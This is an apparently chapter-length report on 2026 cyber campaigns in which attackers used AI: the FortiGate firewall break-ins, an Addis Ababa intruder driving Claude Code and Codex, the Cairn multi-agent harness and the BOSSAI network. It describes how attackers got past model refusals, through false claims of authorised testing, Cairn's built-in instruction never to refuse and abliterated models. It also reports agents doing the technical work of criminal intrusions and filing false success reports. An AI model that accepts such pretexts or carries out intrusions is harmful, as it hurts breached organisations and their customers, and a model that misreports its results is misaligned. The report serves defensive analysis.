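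## Two intrusion campaigns by attackers with little skill

The small influence operations mostly lacked an audience, but an intruder needs only a poorly protected computer. In early 2026, two attackers of modest ability used commercial AI to find such computers. One got into more than 600 firewalls and the other into at least 14 companies, though neither is known to have made any money.

### The FortiGate campaign

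AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These firewalls, made by Fortinet, control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, victims' settings and source code unencrypted and publicly accessible on the attacker's server.

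AWS describes the attacker as probably "a financially motivated individual or small group" with no known link to a state, though headlines referred to one hacker. AWS doesn't explain how it judged the group's size. The amount of software on the server was not a reliable indication of size. AWS notes that so many custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says more broadly that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

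### Why weak passwords were enough

Administrators change a firewall's settings through a login page. On the firewalls in this campaign, that page was open to the internet and required only a password. The attacker's software searched for such pages and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker broke in through a flaw in FortiGate's software.

Guessing passwords works if an attacker tries enough firewalls. If 0.6% of 100,000 exposed firewalls had a guessable password, someone who tried them all would get into 600 without defeating any real defence, and the owners of the other 99,400 might never notice the attempts.

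A firewall is also an unusually good first target because its settings file contains a map of the network and the passwords of staff who connect from outside, often in a form that an intruder can recover. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes an intrusion at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The attacker got in through a read-only account, which was enough to copy the settings file. Two scripts linked to a weakness catalogued in 2019 then probably decrypted the passwords in it. This is consistent with AWS's finding, because the weakness helped the attacker read passwords after getting in. The attacker could then log in to the company's internal network as an employee.

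At several organisations, the attacker copied the entire database of staff credentials. They also targeted backup servers. Criminals often do this before locking a victim's files for ransom, because a victim with working backups can refuse to pay. AWS says this activity is consistent with preparing for a ransomware attack, but doesn't report that the attacker deployed any ransomware.

The figure of 600 is the number of devices, so the number of victims could be lower or higher. Some of the devices belonged to the same organisation. Others seem to have belonged to companies that manage networks for many customers, so one device could expose several businesses.

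### What the AI contributed

AWS found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services but didn't name them. According to Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices*, independent researchers identified them as Claude and DeepSeek. AWS says one service wrote most of the tools and plans, while the attacker consulted the other when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker submitted the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems.

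The scale came mostly from ordinary scripts. Assured (2026) reports that the program CHECKER2 scanned thousands of remote-access connections in parallel, and that its logs covered more than 2,500 potential targets in over 100 countries. Another program, ARXON, passed the results to the language models and received step-by-step attack plans. These accounts don't suggest that each target had its own agent. However, Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found that the same server was running CyberStrikeAI, a ready-made AI tool for testing attacks, so agents may have done more of the hands-on work than AWS describes.

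The attacker's own software was poor. AWS inferred that AI had written it because the comments only repeated the names of functions and more effort had gone into formatting the code than into making it work properly. The software usually did what the attacker needed but broke in unusual situations. The plans cited academic research on AI agents that attack computers, which AWS takes as a sign that the attacker follows the subject, though the model may have added the references itself.

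AWS believes that a campaign of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. This is a judgement by experienced investigators, and nobody knows what the same attacker would have managed without AI. Criminals were automating password guessing long before language models existed, and this attacker also relied on free, well-known attack tools. The uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, was probably small for password guessing and much larger for connecting the tools, sorting through hundreds of stolen settings files and deciding what to try next.

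### Why the attacker gave up on well-defended systems

The attacker's notes record repeated failures inside the better-protected networks. Owners had installed security updates, closed the connections the attacker needed, or were running versions without the known flaw. The final assessment of one victim described its most important systems as "well-protected". AWS found that the AI produced technically accurate commands, but that the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan or repair an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) when it failed.

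Moving on was also a sensible use of time. If an easy target takes ten minutes to try and a difficult one takes three eight-hour days, the attacker could try 144 easy targets in the time one difficult target takes. Even an expert with thousands of addresses left to try might move on, so giving up doesn't prove low skill. The repeated failures before the attacker gave up are good evidence of it, though.

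AWS recommends closing the login page to the internet, requiring a second proof of identity besides the password, installing updates and isolating backups. Any organisation that had done the first two would probably have kept this attacker out. The attacker would then have tried somebody else, so these measures protected individual organisations but did little to shrink the campaign. They would also be less reliable against someone with a grudge against one company, who has no reason to move on.

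### The attacker in Addis Ababa

The other case was discovered because the intruder used a stranger's server as a base. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the intruder's working folder and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, draws on more than 1,000 recovered sessions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The sessions included the intruder's requests and the agents' reasoning and tool use. These sessions and other files in the folder documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

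OALABS identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation behind the best available when it published.

The attacker's copy of Claude Code was stolen from a software developer who had used it on a rented server to design websites. Someone broke into that server on 2 February and, two weeks later, copied everything on it, including the developer's old sessions, to a server the attacker controlled. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that the attacker's folder held other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests that he routinely took over other people's agents.

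### Who did what

The attacker's requests could be as short as "recon this", meaning that Claude should gather information about a target. Claude then looked for services the target had exposed to the internet, researched their known flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked whether it had got in and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in. *Mythos Buster*, flyingpenguin's commentary on the case, quotes a misspelled request in which the attacker asked whether an intruder would have a chance of gaining command-line access. He relied on Claude to judge the result as well as do the work.

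VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the human supplied targets, goals, credentials and prompts, while Claude did most of the technical work. Codex had a smaller part, reviewing reports, researching the market for stolen access and checking the attacker's own machines for suspicious programs.

He doesn't seem to have left the agents running unattended for long. According to flyingpenguin, activity in the logs matched business hours in Addis Ababa. That would mean he supervised his agents more closely than the operator of the Cairn campaign, who ran agents in bulk with almost no supervision.

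The models often accepted his claims that he was doing authorised security testing. OALABS counted only nine policy violations, or logged blocks, from Claude and one from Codex. That is less than 1% of the sessions, but the rate for criminal requests was higher if the total includes the developer's website work, which was also in the recovered folders. VPNCentral reports that Codex turned down several requests, including one to scan a live target without authorisation, so the count of one probably leaves out refusals given in ordinary replies.

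Stricter models would have drawbacks too. OALABS ran into several blocks while using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs, and one of its researchers argued against more restrictions because they would hinder legitimate testers. The attacker could also have switched to a less restrictive model.

### What went wrong for him

The attacker had more success breaking into companies than making money from it. Claude wrote reports estimating what the stolen data might be worth, including one titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by projected value. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to profit from the data, though he eventually obtained a list of options that included extortion and selling access. He also tried to get into a stolen bitcoin wallet. OALABS found nothing in the logs to confirm that he took any funds or sold anything.

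He may still have earned money, because he could have arranged a sale in a messaging app that left no trace in the agents' logs. AI can also be used for this stage of the crime. VPNCentral describes an earlier case in which an attacker used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations and had it write the ransom notes. But an attacker with a ranked list of valuable data still has much to do before getting paid. A seller of stolen access needs a buyer who trusts them, and an extortionist has to frighten a company into paying and then collect the money without getting caught.

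He was also bad at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to improve his CV, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. While investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. He then copied the agent, with its complete history, onto a server whose owner could read everything. OALABS believes, from this and other evidence, that he is a young man living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

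### Breadth against depth

| | FortiGate campaign | Addis Ababa case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person or a small group | Probably one young man |
| Breadth | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries | At least 14 companies |
| Usual way in | Weak or reused passwords | Known flaws in exposed services |
| Depth | Complete credential databases at several organisations, little success against well-defended systems | Credentials, databases and financial records |
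| Main role of AI | Writing tools and plans | Carrying out the intrusion |
| Cost to the attacker | Unknown, used at least two commercial AI services | Unknown, but Claude was stolen |
| Result | No ransomware or payment reported | No confirmed profit |

The campaigns differed in breadth more because of method than skill. A script can try a password in a moment, so the FortiGate attacker could repeat the attempt across the world. Researching a company's services and writing code for a particular flaw takes longer, even for an agent, and in Addis Ababa a person was choosing the targets.

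It is harder to say which attacker got deeper. Both reached sensitive data, and the FortiGate attacker's failures are well known only because that attacker wrote them down. The other attacker made 14 breaches, but his success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many companies he tried. Fourteen breaches in 20 attempts would mean his agents were formidable, but if he tried 2,000 companies, he may have been breaching the weakest ones, much as the FortiGate attacker did.

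Neither investigation estimated what the AI cost. The stolen copies of Claude presumably ran on accounts that other people were paying for. If so, most of the work cost the Addis Ababa attacker almost nothing. Making attacks expensive is a weaker defence against thieves, because they can pass the expense on to their victims.

### Which skills the AI replaced

According to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, the agents "did all the legwork". That is close to the truth for the technical work in Addis Ababa. Given short requests, the agents looked up known flaws, wrote code, searched through stolen files and drafted reports, all of which used to take training or a lot of patience. In the FortiGate campaign, AI did most of the programming and planning, but the attacker still struggled when a plan failed.

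The two cases differ most on exploits. The FortiGate attacker couldn't get custom exploits to work, but at around the same time Claude wrote working ones for the attacker in Addis Ababa. The harness may explain much of this difference, because an agent that runs its own code sees the error message and can try again, while a person following a written plan has to understand what went wrong. The Addis Ababa attacker's targets may also have been easier to exploit.

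AI models are quickly getting better at developing exploits. The security company Forescout found in 2026 that half of the models it tested could produce working exploits on their own, whereas 93% had failed at exploit development a year earlier. The best performers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, did not need complicated instructions. The FortiGate attacker's trouble with exploits is therefore a poor guide to what a similar person could do now.

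Better exploits don't help attackers against a flaw that the owner has already fixed. The exploits in the Addis Ababa case targeted publicly known flaws, so prompt updates should have blocked them. Updates offer less protection if beginners can use AI to find unknown flaws. Forescout found four such flaws in one program, but its researchers are specialists who added their own extensions to the software they used, so this isn't evidence that a beginner could do the same.

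Neither attacker was a complete beginner. AWS rates the FortiGate attacker's ability as low to medium and says they could run standard attack tools and automate routine tasks. The man in Addis Ababa could manage several remote servers, move an agent between them and use the vocabulary of security testing. Claude helped him even with the break-in that gave him the developer's copy, so the logs don't show how much he could have done alone. The evidence supports the claim that a person with some technical knowledge can now do work that used to require an expert, which is a weaker claim than the headlines made.

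AI didn't supply the judgement that would have kept either attacker hidden. Claude could probably have explained why a criminal shouldn't edit a CV on the machine used for break-ins, but the attacker who did this would have had to think to ask. An agent that does exactly what it is told doesn't replace the skill of knowing which questions to ask.

Investigators could study these two attackers closely because one left files on a public server and the other left his on a stranger's server. Someone with the same tools and better habits might have broken into just as many networks without leaving a record, so these cases don't show that people who attack with AI are usually careless.

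## The Cairn campaign: AI agents against more than 1,200 websites

In September 2026 the firm Gambit Security reported that criminals attacking online marketplaces had used several AI harnesses, including one called Cairn. Many harnesses have a browser-based control panel, which some operators leave unprotected. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, looked for unprotected panels using search engines that index internet-connected computers. From about 2 October he found more than 20 Cairn panels that appeared to belong to criminals, and through them he watched agents break into websites.

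According to Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), anyone who opened such a panel could see the targets, the operator's orders, the weaknesses the agents had found and the passwords they had collected. One operator had included the login for the server that stored the stolen data. Fagerland also found many panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, who were exposing their clients' weaknesses.

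This mistake is easy to make because Cairn ships without a login and operators have to add their own protection, as slabb (2026) found by reading its source code and running a copy for *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*. The operators of all the malicious panels NorForge found seemed to be after money, and Fagerland assumed that state-backed attackers would know how to secure theirs. But on 10 September, Amazon had found an open panel that a China-linked attacker was using against universities, according to Greig (2026) in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*.

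### How the shared board works

oritera's *Cairn*, the developer's own description, presents the software as a general-purpose problem-solving engine. Each task is a project with a starting point, such as a web address, and a goal. The agents never message one another. Instead, they use a shared board to record facts, which are things an agent has found out, and intents, which are lines of investigation to pursue next.

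An agent reads the whole board and proposes intents based on the facts so far. An ordinary program assigns each intent to an agent, which investigates and posts its findings as a new fact. Agents also record failures so that later agents can avoid repeating them. This continues until an agent judges that the project has met its goal. In an example from *CAIRN* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two agents working on a difficult mathematics problem independently checked a pair of prime numbers and posted their results. A new intent then drew on both results and led to the answer.

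The operator can add a hint to the board at any time, and every agent on the project sees it the next time it reads the board. For example, an operator who learns that the target has just merged with another company could post that in one sentence, and all the agents could start investigating both. Mistakes can spread the same way. oritera calls facts confirmed and objective, but Xu and colleagues point out that a fact is only what an agent reported, and later evidence may contradict it.

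Each project has its own board, so a hint reaches only the agents on that project. An operator directing hundreds of projects must start each one with suitable instructions, and Fagerland found signs that the busiest attackers had automated this. One typical set of instructions described the targets as real online shops in four countries, with traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million, where software had confirmed that customers could place orders. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that the instructions described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. This was enough because the agents worked out the intermediate steps themselves.

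Having several agents work on one target can save time but usually costs more. Xu and colleagues compared Cairn with a single agent running the same model on 52 mathematics and security problems. On the 17 that took the most effort, Cairn finished first 13 times and cut the average time from 47 minutes to 25, but used 3.7 times as many tokens per problem on average. The single agent finished first on 30 of the 40 security problems. A criminal with a long list of websites and no deadline might therefore do better with a simpler harness. This is uncertain, though, because most of the security problems were short, and Cairn's extra token use shrank as the problems got harder.

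### One hacker or a cluster

NorForge grouped the malicious panels into clusters of related activity. The largest, AIA0001, had 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects. It mostly targeted organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia, apparently to gain lasting access to online shops and payment systems and make money from them later. The agents began on 25 September, and by mid-October they had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached more than 100 companies. Neither NorForge nor Reuters explains why there were more sites than projects. The site count may be more recent, or some projects may have covered several sites.

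These numbers imply that many intrusions were running at once. The campaign targeted 1,200 sites in three weeks, or about 57 a day, and successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, about 55 attempts would have been under way at any moment. Davenport thinks one person can keep track of about ten agents, far fewer than that, so the operator must have left most of them unsupervised.

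Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) attributes the campaign to one person. Fagerland's report is less definite and refers to the cluster as both an "actor" and a "group". Information in the panels linked them to each other, and they shared a language and mostly used the same hosting provider. This is good evidence of common control, but two or three partners using the same automated system could have left the same traces. The short instructions and the automation do make a lone operator plausible. NorForge states high confidence that the cluster was malicious, not that one person ran it.

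AIA0001 was one of several attackers. Reuters reports that another operator whom Fagerland observed stole a large collection of credit card data, and that a third tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups or individuals misusing the software.

### What the victims confirmed

NorForge did not name the victims, but Reuters identified some of them by reading the panels itself. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had affected a separate website that held only product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a report of an attack on a site run by one of its suppliers. Two smaller businesses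 acknowledged breaches. The other companies Reuters contacted did not reply.

These answers suggest that a famous name on the list doesn't necessarily mean a serious breach. A support site may contain nothing valuable, although an intruder can sometimes use a minor site to reach more important systems. Reuters could not determine how much data the attackers took, and neither Reuters nor NorForge reports that this cluster made any money.

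The total of more than 100 breached sites is also less certain than the individually confirmed breaches. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) says that NorForge directly verified some breaches, for example by finding the attackers' access tools on the sites. The evidence for the others seems to be the agents' own records, and an agent can wrongly report that it has met its goal. Operators also used different criteria for success.

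The open panels put the victims at further risk by exposing hundreds of passwords and other secrets, 11% of which an automated check classed as still valid. Anyone who found a panel could have copied and used these secrets, even if the original attacker never did.

### What a break-in costs

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success, so the average cost per breach is c/p. NorForge estimated that each project cost about $5, including those that failed or stopped early, and that about 10% succeeded. The average cost per breach was therefore about $5/0.1, or $50.

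The published totals lead to a similar result. With 100 successes in 1,200 attempts, the success rate is about 8.3%, so at $5 per attempt each breach cost $60. Reuters reports a total of roughly $5,000, or $50 per breach and a little over $4 per site. Rounding could explain the differences. But these figures all depend on the same estimate of model use, and NorForge couldn't see how many tokens the agents had used. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

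The estimate also covers only the models, not the servers, the work of compiling a list of shops or the effort of turning access into money. But an attacker who uses stolen AI accounts, as the man in Addis Ababa did, could pay much less.

An attacker who doesn't mind which site is breached can also improve the odds by attacking more sites. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Attacking 50 sites at $5 each costs $250.

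| Success rate per site | Average cost of a breach | Expected breaches among 50 sites | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 8.3% | $60 | 4.2 | 98.7% |
| 5% | $100 | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 1% | $500 | 0.5 | 39.5% |

Cutting the success rate from 10% to 5% doubles the attacker's average cost per breach, but the attacker is still very likely to breach at least one of the 50 sites.

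### When targets aren't independent or alike

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If instead all 50 shops run the same software, and the agents have a 10% chance of finding a flaw in it, they get into either all 50 shops or none. The expected number of breaches is still five, but the chance of at least one falls from 99.5% to 10%. Real shops are somewhere in between, because many share software but set it up differently.

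The formula also assumes that the targets are equally vulnerable. If one site has a 20% chance of being breached and another has none, the chance of at least one breach is 20%. If both have a 10% chance, the average is the same but the chance of at least one breach is slightly lower, at 19%. For a given average, differences between sites therefore don't reduce the attacker's chance of succeeding somewhere. They matter much more to the owners, because a shop with an unrepaired flaw may face a risk well above the 8% average, and a well-run shop may face one well below it.

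The 8.3% rate applies to shops that AIA0001 had selected for their traffic and working checkouts, so it may be wrong for websites in general. A different campaign shows how much selection and preparation could matter. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of them. They were mostly interested in semiconductors, defence and human rights groups, and Unit 42 thinks with moderate confidence that they were collecting intelligence for China.

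That is a success rate of up to 53%, but the attackers had help that a random probe would lack. At least one operation began with network addresses and shared passwords that someone had gathered beforehand. The attackers also repeated some failed attempts with a stronger model. Both practices can raise p, but they also raise c, because research takes time and every repeat uses more tokens. An attacker targeting particular organisations has to accept the higher c, whereas AIA0001 could move on to the next shop.

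Persistence also affects both numbers. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes the operation that Amazon discovered against universities in East Asia. The operator gave the agents a list of internet addresses and asked for "shell access", the ability to run commands on a computer. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on one service without success, then more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. They finally got in through a previously unknown flaw in another program. Stopping the agents after 16 hours would have reduced the operator's spending, but the agents would not have gained access.

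### Why small sites become worth attacking

Small organisations have long benefited from attackers' lack of time. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes two criminals who obtained more than 100,000 working logins in 2016, sorted the organisations by popularity and broke into Uber. They had time to use only one other set of logins before their arrest, so the other organisations on the list were spared.

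Agents remove much of that protection. If a successful breach is worth v to the attacker, an attempt is worthwhile when v is greater than c/p. Suppose a human intruder's time costs $500 per attempt and one attempt in ten succeeds. A breach then has to bring in more than $5,000. If agents cost $5 per attempt and succeed at the same rate, a breach worth $100 is profitable. NorForge concluded that smaller online shops have become financially viable targets for the first time, according to *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026).

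The value v must be net of the cost of turning access into money, which the man in Addis Ababa struggled to do. AIA0001 could have breached 100 companies and still lost money.

Even modest improvements in security can raise the attacker's costs. At $5 per attempt, lowering p from 10% to 8% raises the average cost of a breach from $50 to $62.50. That wouldn't deter someone who expects to earn thousands from each breach, but they could do less damage on a fixed budget. Spending $5,000 on 1,000 attempts would produce 80 breaches instead of 100.

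One shop that improves its security barely changes the average success rate. Companies that make or host shop software can do more, because they can repair thousands of sites at once with automatic updates. Unit 42 found mostly familiar weaknesses in its cases, including weak passwords and old flaws with known fixes, so routine measures should lower p considerably. Those measures can't stop every attack, though. The agents at the university found a flaw that had no fix, and Fagerland was impressed by some of the techniques that AIA0001's agents used.

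Site owners may also have time to react, because these agents probe the real site, whereas Zenity's researchers rehearsed on a copy of Moltbook's feed. Trying 30,000 passwords in about six hours means making more than 80 attempts a minute. A limit on login attempts would slow this down, and an alert could notify the owner. A small shop may have nobody to read the alert, so automatic blocking by its hosting company would help more.

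### Whether publishing such tools helps testers more than criminals

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and testers use much the same software as criminals. The argument for publishing Cairn is that it makes this work cheaper and lets people without a large budget test their own systems. At AIA0001's estimated cost, a shop owner would pay about $5 for each test of their one site, while the attacker has to pay for roughly ten failures to find one vulnerable shop. Cairn also keeps a readable record of what the agents tried, which a tester can use to explain the results to a client.

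Testers, though, need permission, must avoid damaging the client's systems and should look for every serious weakness, while a criminal needs to find only one. A test also improves security only if someone fixes the weaknesses found. The website owners most at risk are often those who don't install updates, and they are unlikely to run an AI testing tool.

Cairn's purpose is disputed. Amazon described it as a research and problem-solving engine for defenders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), and its author told followers on X that it "was not designed for hacking attacks". Yet oritera's own description presents penetration testing as the first field in which Cairn has proved itself, and advertises that it was the only system to solve all 54 problems in an attack-testing contest with 610 teams. The description permits use only with the system owner's authorisation, a condition criminals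 can ignore. Unit 42 also found that Cairn's standard instructions tell the model never to refuse a task, as Zorz reports. The attackers who used Cairn added a false claim that every job was authorised, and neither of the two Chinese model families they used refused.

By Zorz's count, four security companies had documented attackers using Cairn by late November, all within about two months. This shows that criminals find it useful, but not how much less they would have achieved without it. They could have used other free harnesses, and the attackers in Unit 42's cases were skilled enough to build their own modified version. A single agent without Cairn was faster on most of the security problems Xu and colleagues tested. That suggests much of the added capability comes from the model, although the experiment didn't test how useful Cairn is for managing hundreds of projects.

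The benefits to testers are even harder to measure. Successful tests rarely make the news, and the open panels are a poor sample of users. About 3,000 people have bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but that number measures interest, and it doesn't separate testers from criminals. There is too little evidence to say which group has gained more.

Withdrawing Cairn now would achieve little, because anyone with a copy can keep using it. The case for changing its defaults is stronger. Developers could remove the instruction never to refuse, which honest testers would miss less than criminals because testers can show that they have permission. A determined attacker could put the instruction back, but some of the operators in these cases never even added a password to their panel. Requiring a login would protect testers' clients and stop strangers from copying the secrets that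 criminals collect, but it would also have kept Fagerland from seeing most of these attacks.

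## The BOSSAI network: what goes wrong when one person runs many agents

Agents that use Cairn share their findings on a board, so an operator can leave them alone for hours. The operator of another network, BOSSAI, shared findings between his agents by hand. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes how one man in Taiwan used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries and got into a few of them.

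The evidence came from the man's own server, which first looked like a badly configured development machine, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, his commands and his victims' data. The files recorded failed work as well as break-ins, so they give an unusually full picture of how agents go wrong.

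### How the roles fitted together

Some of the agents built and maintained the operator's servers, while others looked for weaknesses, carried out attacks or wrote reports, though the roles sometimes overlapped. Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, reports that nine of the 12 agents were active during the period Acronis examined. The operator used free AI tools for security testing and connected his agents to the standard programs that human testers use.

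The agents couldn't message one another. If one agent found a promising website and another was better at attacking it, the operator pasted the first agent's report into the second. He was the only link between the nine active agents, which made 36 possible pairs. He could catch a mistake before it spread, but findings also went no further while he was asleep or busy.

### What the agents reached

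The targets included emergency services, banks, universities, military systems, online shops and gambling sites. The Hacker News reports that the agents took data from or gained access to about ten organisations in three countries. If "hundreds" of targets means at least 200, the success rate was 5% at most, compared with about 8% in the largest Cairn campaign. The comparison is rough because the agents only scanned some of BOSSAI's targets.

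| Country | What the agents obtained | What they failed to get, or may have failed to get |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Emergency dispatch records for seven Taipei districts, access to at least 18 database tables at a fire-dispatch supplier, account data from a lender | No confirmed access to the national fire agency's login portal |
| Thailand | Data from three universities, including an administrator table with 2,563 rows at one of them | Two more universities had a confirmed flaw, but there was no confirmed theft |
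| Mexico | About 206,800 phone records with names and addresses, and 124,000 more from a directory site | Mostly bulk collection of listings |

In Thailand, the agents picked out 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three of those institutions. Nobody has published how many of the 45 they seriously tried to break into.

The agents found a Taipei ambulance platform that showed patient records from 2018, including heart readings and video, to anyone who visited. Acronis says in its summary that the attacker stole medical data, but The Hacker News points out that in its detailed account of this platform, Acronis says only that the records were exposed. The evidence is stronger that the attacker stole the dispatch records, which contained the time, type and street-level location of each incident.

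### One operator or three suspects

In mid-November, Taiwanese authorities announced arrests that complicate the story that one person ran BOSSAI. 張 (2026) reports in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制* that the Investigation Bureau alleges three men set it up on rented servers abroad. From April, they allegedly used it to break into ambulance dispatch systems and sold details of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which could reach families before their competitors.

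According to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), the investigation began in September, when police caught a customer of the three men, a funeral operator who had allegedly told bereaved families that a public agency had sent him. Police traced his information to the three men and also arrested a fourth, who had allegedly sold the funeral operator radios for listening in on fire service calls. A court ordered two of the three held in custody, and prosecutors released the third on bail. No court has convicted any of them.

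The two accounts may be compatible. Acronis is highly confident that the operator was one person in the city of Hualien, and investigators searched the Hualien region, among other places. One of the three suspects could have run the agents while the other two found buyers or helped in ways that left no trace on the server. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that the suspects took part in all the attacks Acronis describes.

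The accounts also differ on what the agents achieved. The Bureau alleges break-ins at the national fire agency and the Taoyuan fire department, but Acronis found no confirmed access to the national agency's portal. Radar Digital says Acronis observed the network for 12 days, so if the attacks did begin in April, the count of ten organisations could be much too low.

If the allegations are true, BOSSAI's operator already had a buyer waiting, which the man in Addis Ababa seems to have lacked. Acronis had found no clear goal in his case beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. But the agents may not have been essential to the funeral scheme, since the buyer was allegedly getting similar information from a second-hand radio.

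### Why the operator fell back on weaker models

Commercial models helped the operator build his servers and write code, but Acronis reports that they refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese open-weight models also refused and lectured him on computer crime law. Several models asked him to prove that the work was legal and refused to continue when he didn't.

Other attackers, including the man in Addis Ababa, got further by claiming that their work was authorised. Acronis doesn't know whether a forged letter of permission would have worked for BOSSAI's operator. The refusals may therefore be due as much to how he asked as to how resistant the models were to misuse.

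A request to set up a server looks much the same from a shopkeeper as from a thief, so a model given only that request has little reason to refuse. The operator could therefore use the best models for innocent-looking parts of the job, such as setting up servers, and needed a substitute only for the rest.

Because of the commercial models' refusals, he mostly carried out the attacks with "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to remove their tendency to refuse. He had to run them on his own and rented hardware, which limited their computing power. They were also less reliable than the commercial models, sometimes missing targets or reporting flaws that didn't exist.

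His retreat had a disadvantage for defenders too, because a developer can't monitor a model running on an attacker's own machines. When the developer hosts the model, it may notice misuse before anyone gets hurt, and it can close the account. Refusals are still worth having if they slow attackers down this much, even though they push the more determined ones to models that developers can't monitor.

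### Skipped targets and imaginary flaws

The operator gave his agents a lot of freedom and told them not to bother him. While searching for targets in Mexico, one agent found a computer belonging to the Honduran military and dropped it as out of scope. Acronis treats this as a missed opportunity, but the operator might have disagreed, since hacking a foreign army could bring someone who sells phone lists and ambulance records far more trouble than money. Either way, the agent made a choice that he might have wanted to make himself.

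Acronis warns that without restrictions, agents may drift from their task or make decisions a human operator wouldn't. Tighter limits make drift less likely, but they also make an agent more likely to discard something valuable that its instructions didn't cover.

The agents' reports were also often wrong. A scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, and some agents mistook failed tests for discoveries. Lagonsin reports that more than half of the findings one testing tool rated high or critical were false.

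Such errors take a long time to sort out. Suppose a tool with that error rate produces 200 serious findings in a week, and each takes 15 minutes to check. The operator would spend 50 hours checking them, more than half of it on flaws that don't exist. If he skipped the checks, he would sometimes paste an imaginary flaw into the next agent, which could then waste hours trying to exploit it. He could ask another agent to check the findings, but models often make the same mistakes as each other.

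Acronis found that the agents produced more than the operator could handle. More agents would have made this worse. A team of human criminals would also produce reports, but its members could discuss their findings and bring only the best ones to the boss.

### What independence saves and what it costs

An operator who answers every question his agents ask soon runs out of time, but if he answers none, the agents have to guess what he wants. Suppose n agents each make q decisions a day, and the operator needs m minutes to review each one. With T minutes a day, he can review at most T/m decisions, or a share T/(nqm) of the total, and the agents settle the rest on their own.

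The table assumes that each agent makes 100 decisions a day, that the operator works eight hours and spends two minutes on each review, and that he would have disagreed with 5% of the decisions he doesn't see.

| Agents | Decisions per day | Share the operator can review | Unreviewed decisions he would have disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 9 | 900 | 27% | 33 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.4% | 488 |
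| 1,200 | 120,000 | 0.2% | 5,988 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Once the operator's day is full, every extra agent adds decisions that nobody reviews, even if each agent is as reliable as the first. Better instructions can lower the 5%. The operator can also ask to see only the doubtful cases, which helps when the agents recognise them. The agent that found the Honduran computer treated it as a simple question of scope, so it might not have reported the case even under a rule to report doubtful ones.

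How much this matters depends on what the operator wants. Wrongly skipping a shop made little difference to the largest Cairn cluster, but a single bad decision can ruin the operation for someone who wants one company's records or has to stay hidden.

BOSSAI used its operator's attention badly. He spent time copying text between windows, which took no judgement, while the agents kept from him questions that only he could answer, such as whether a foreign military was worth the risk.

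### Shankar's attack on himself

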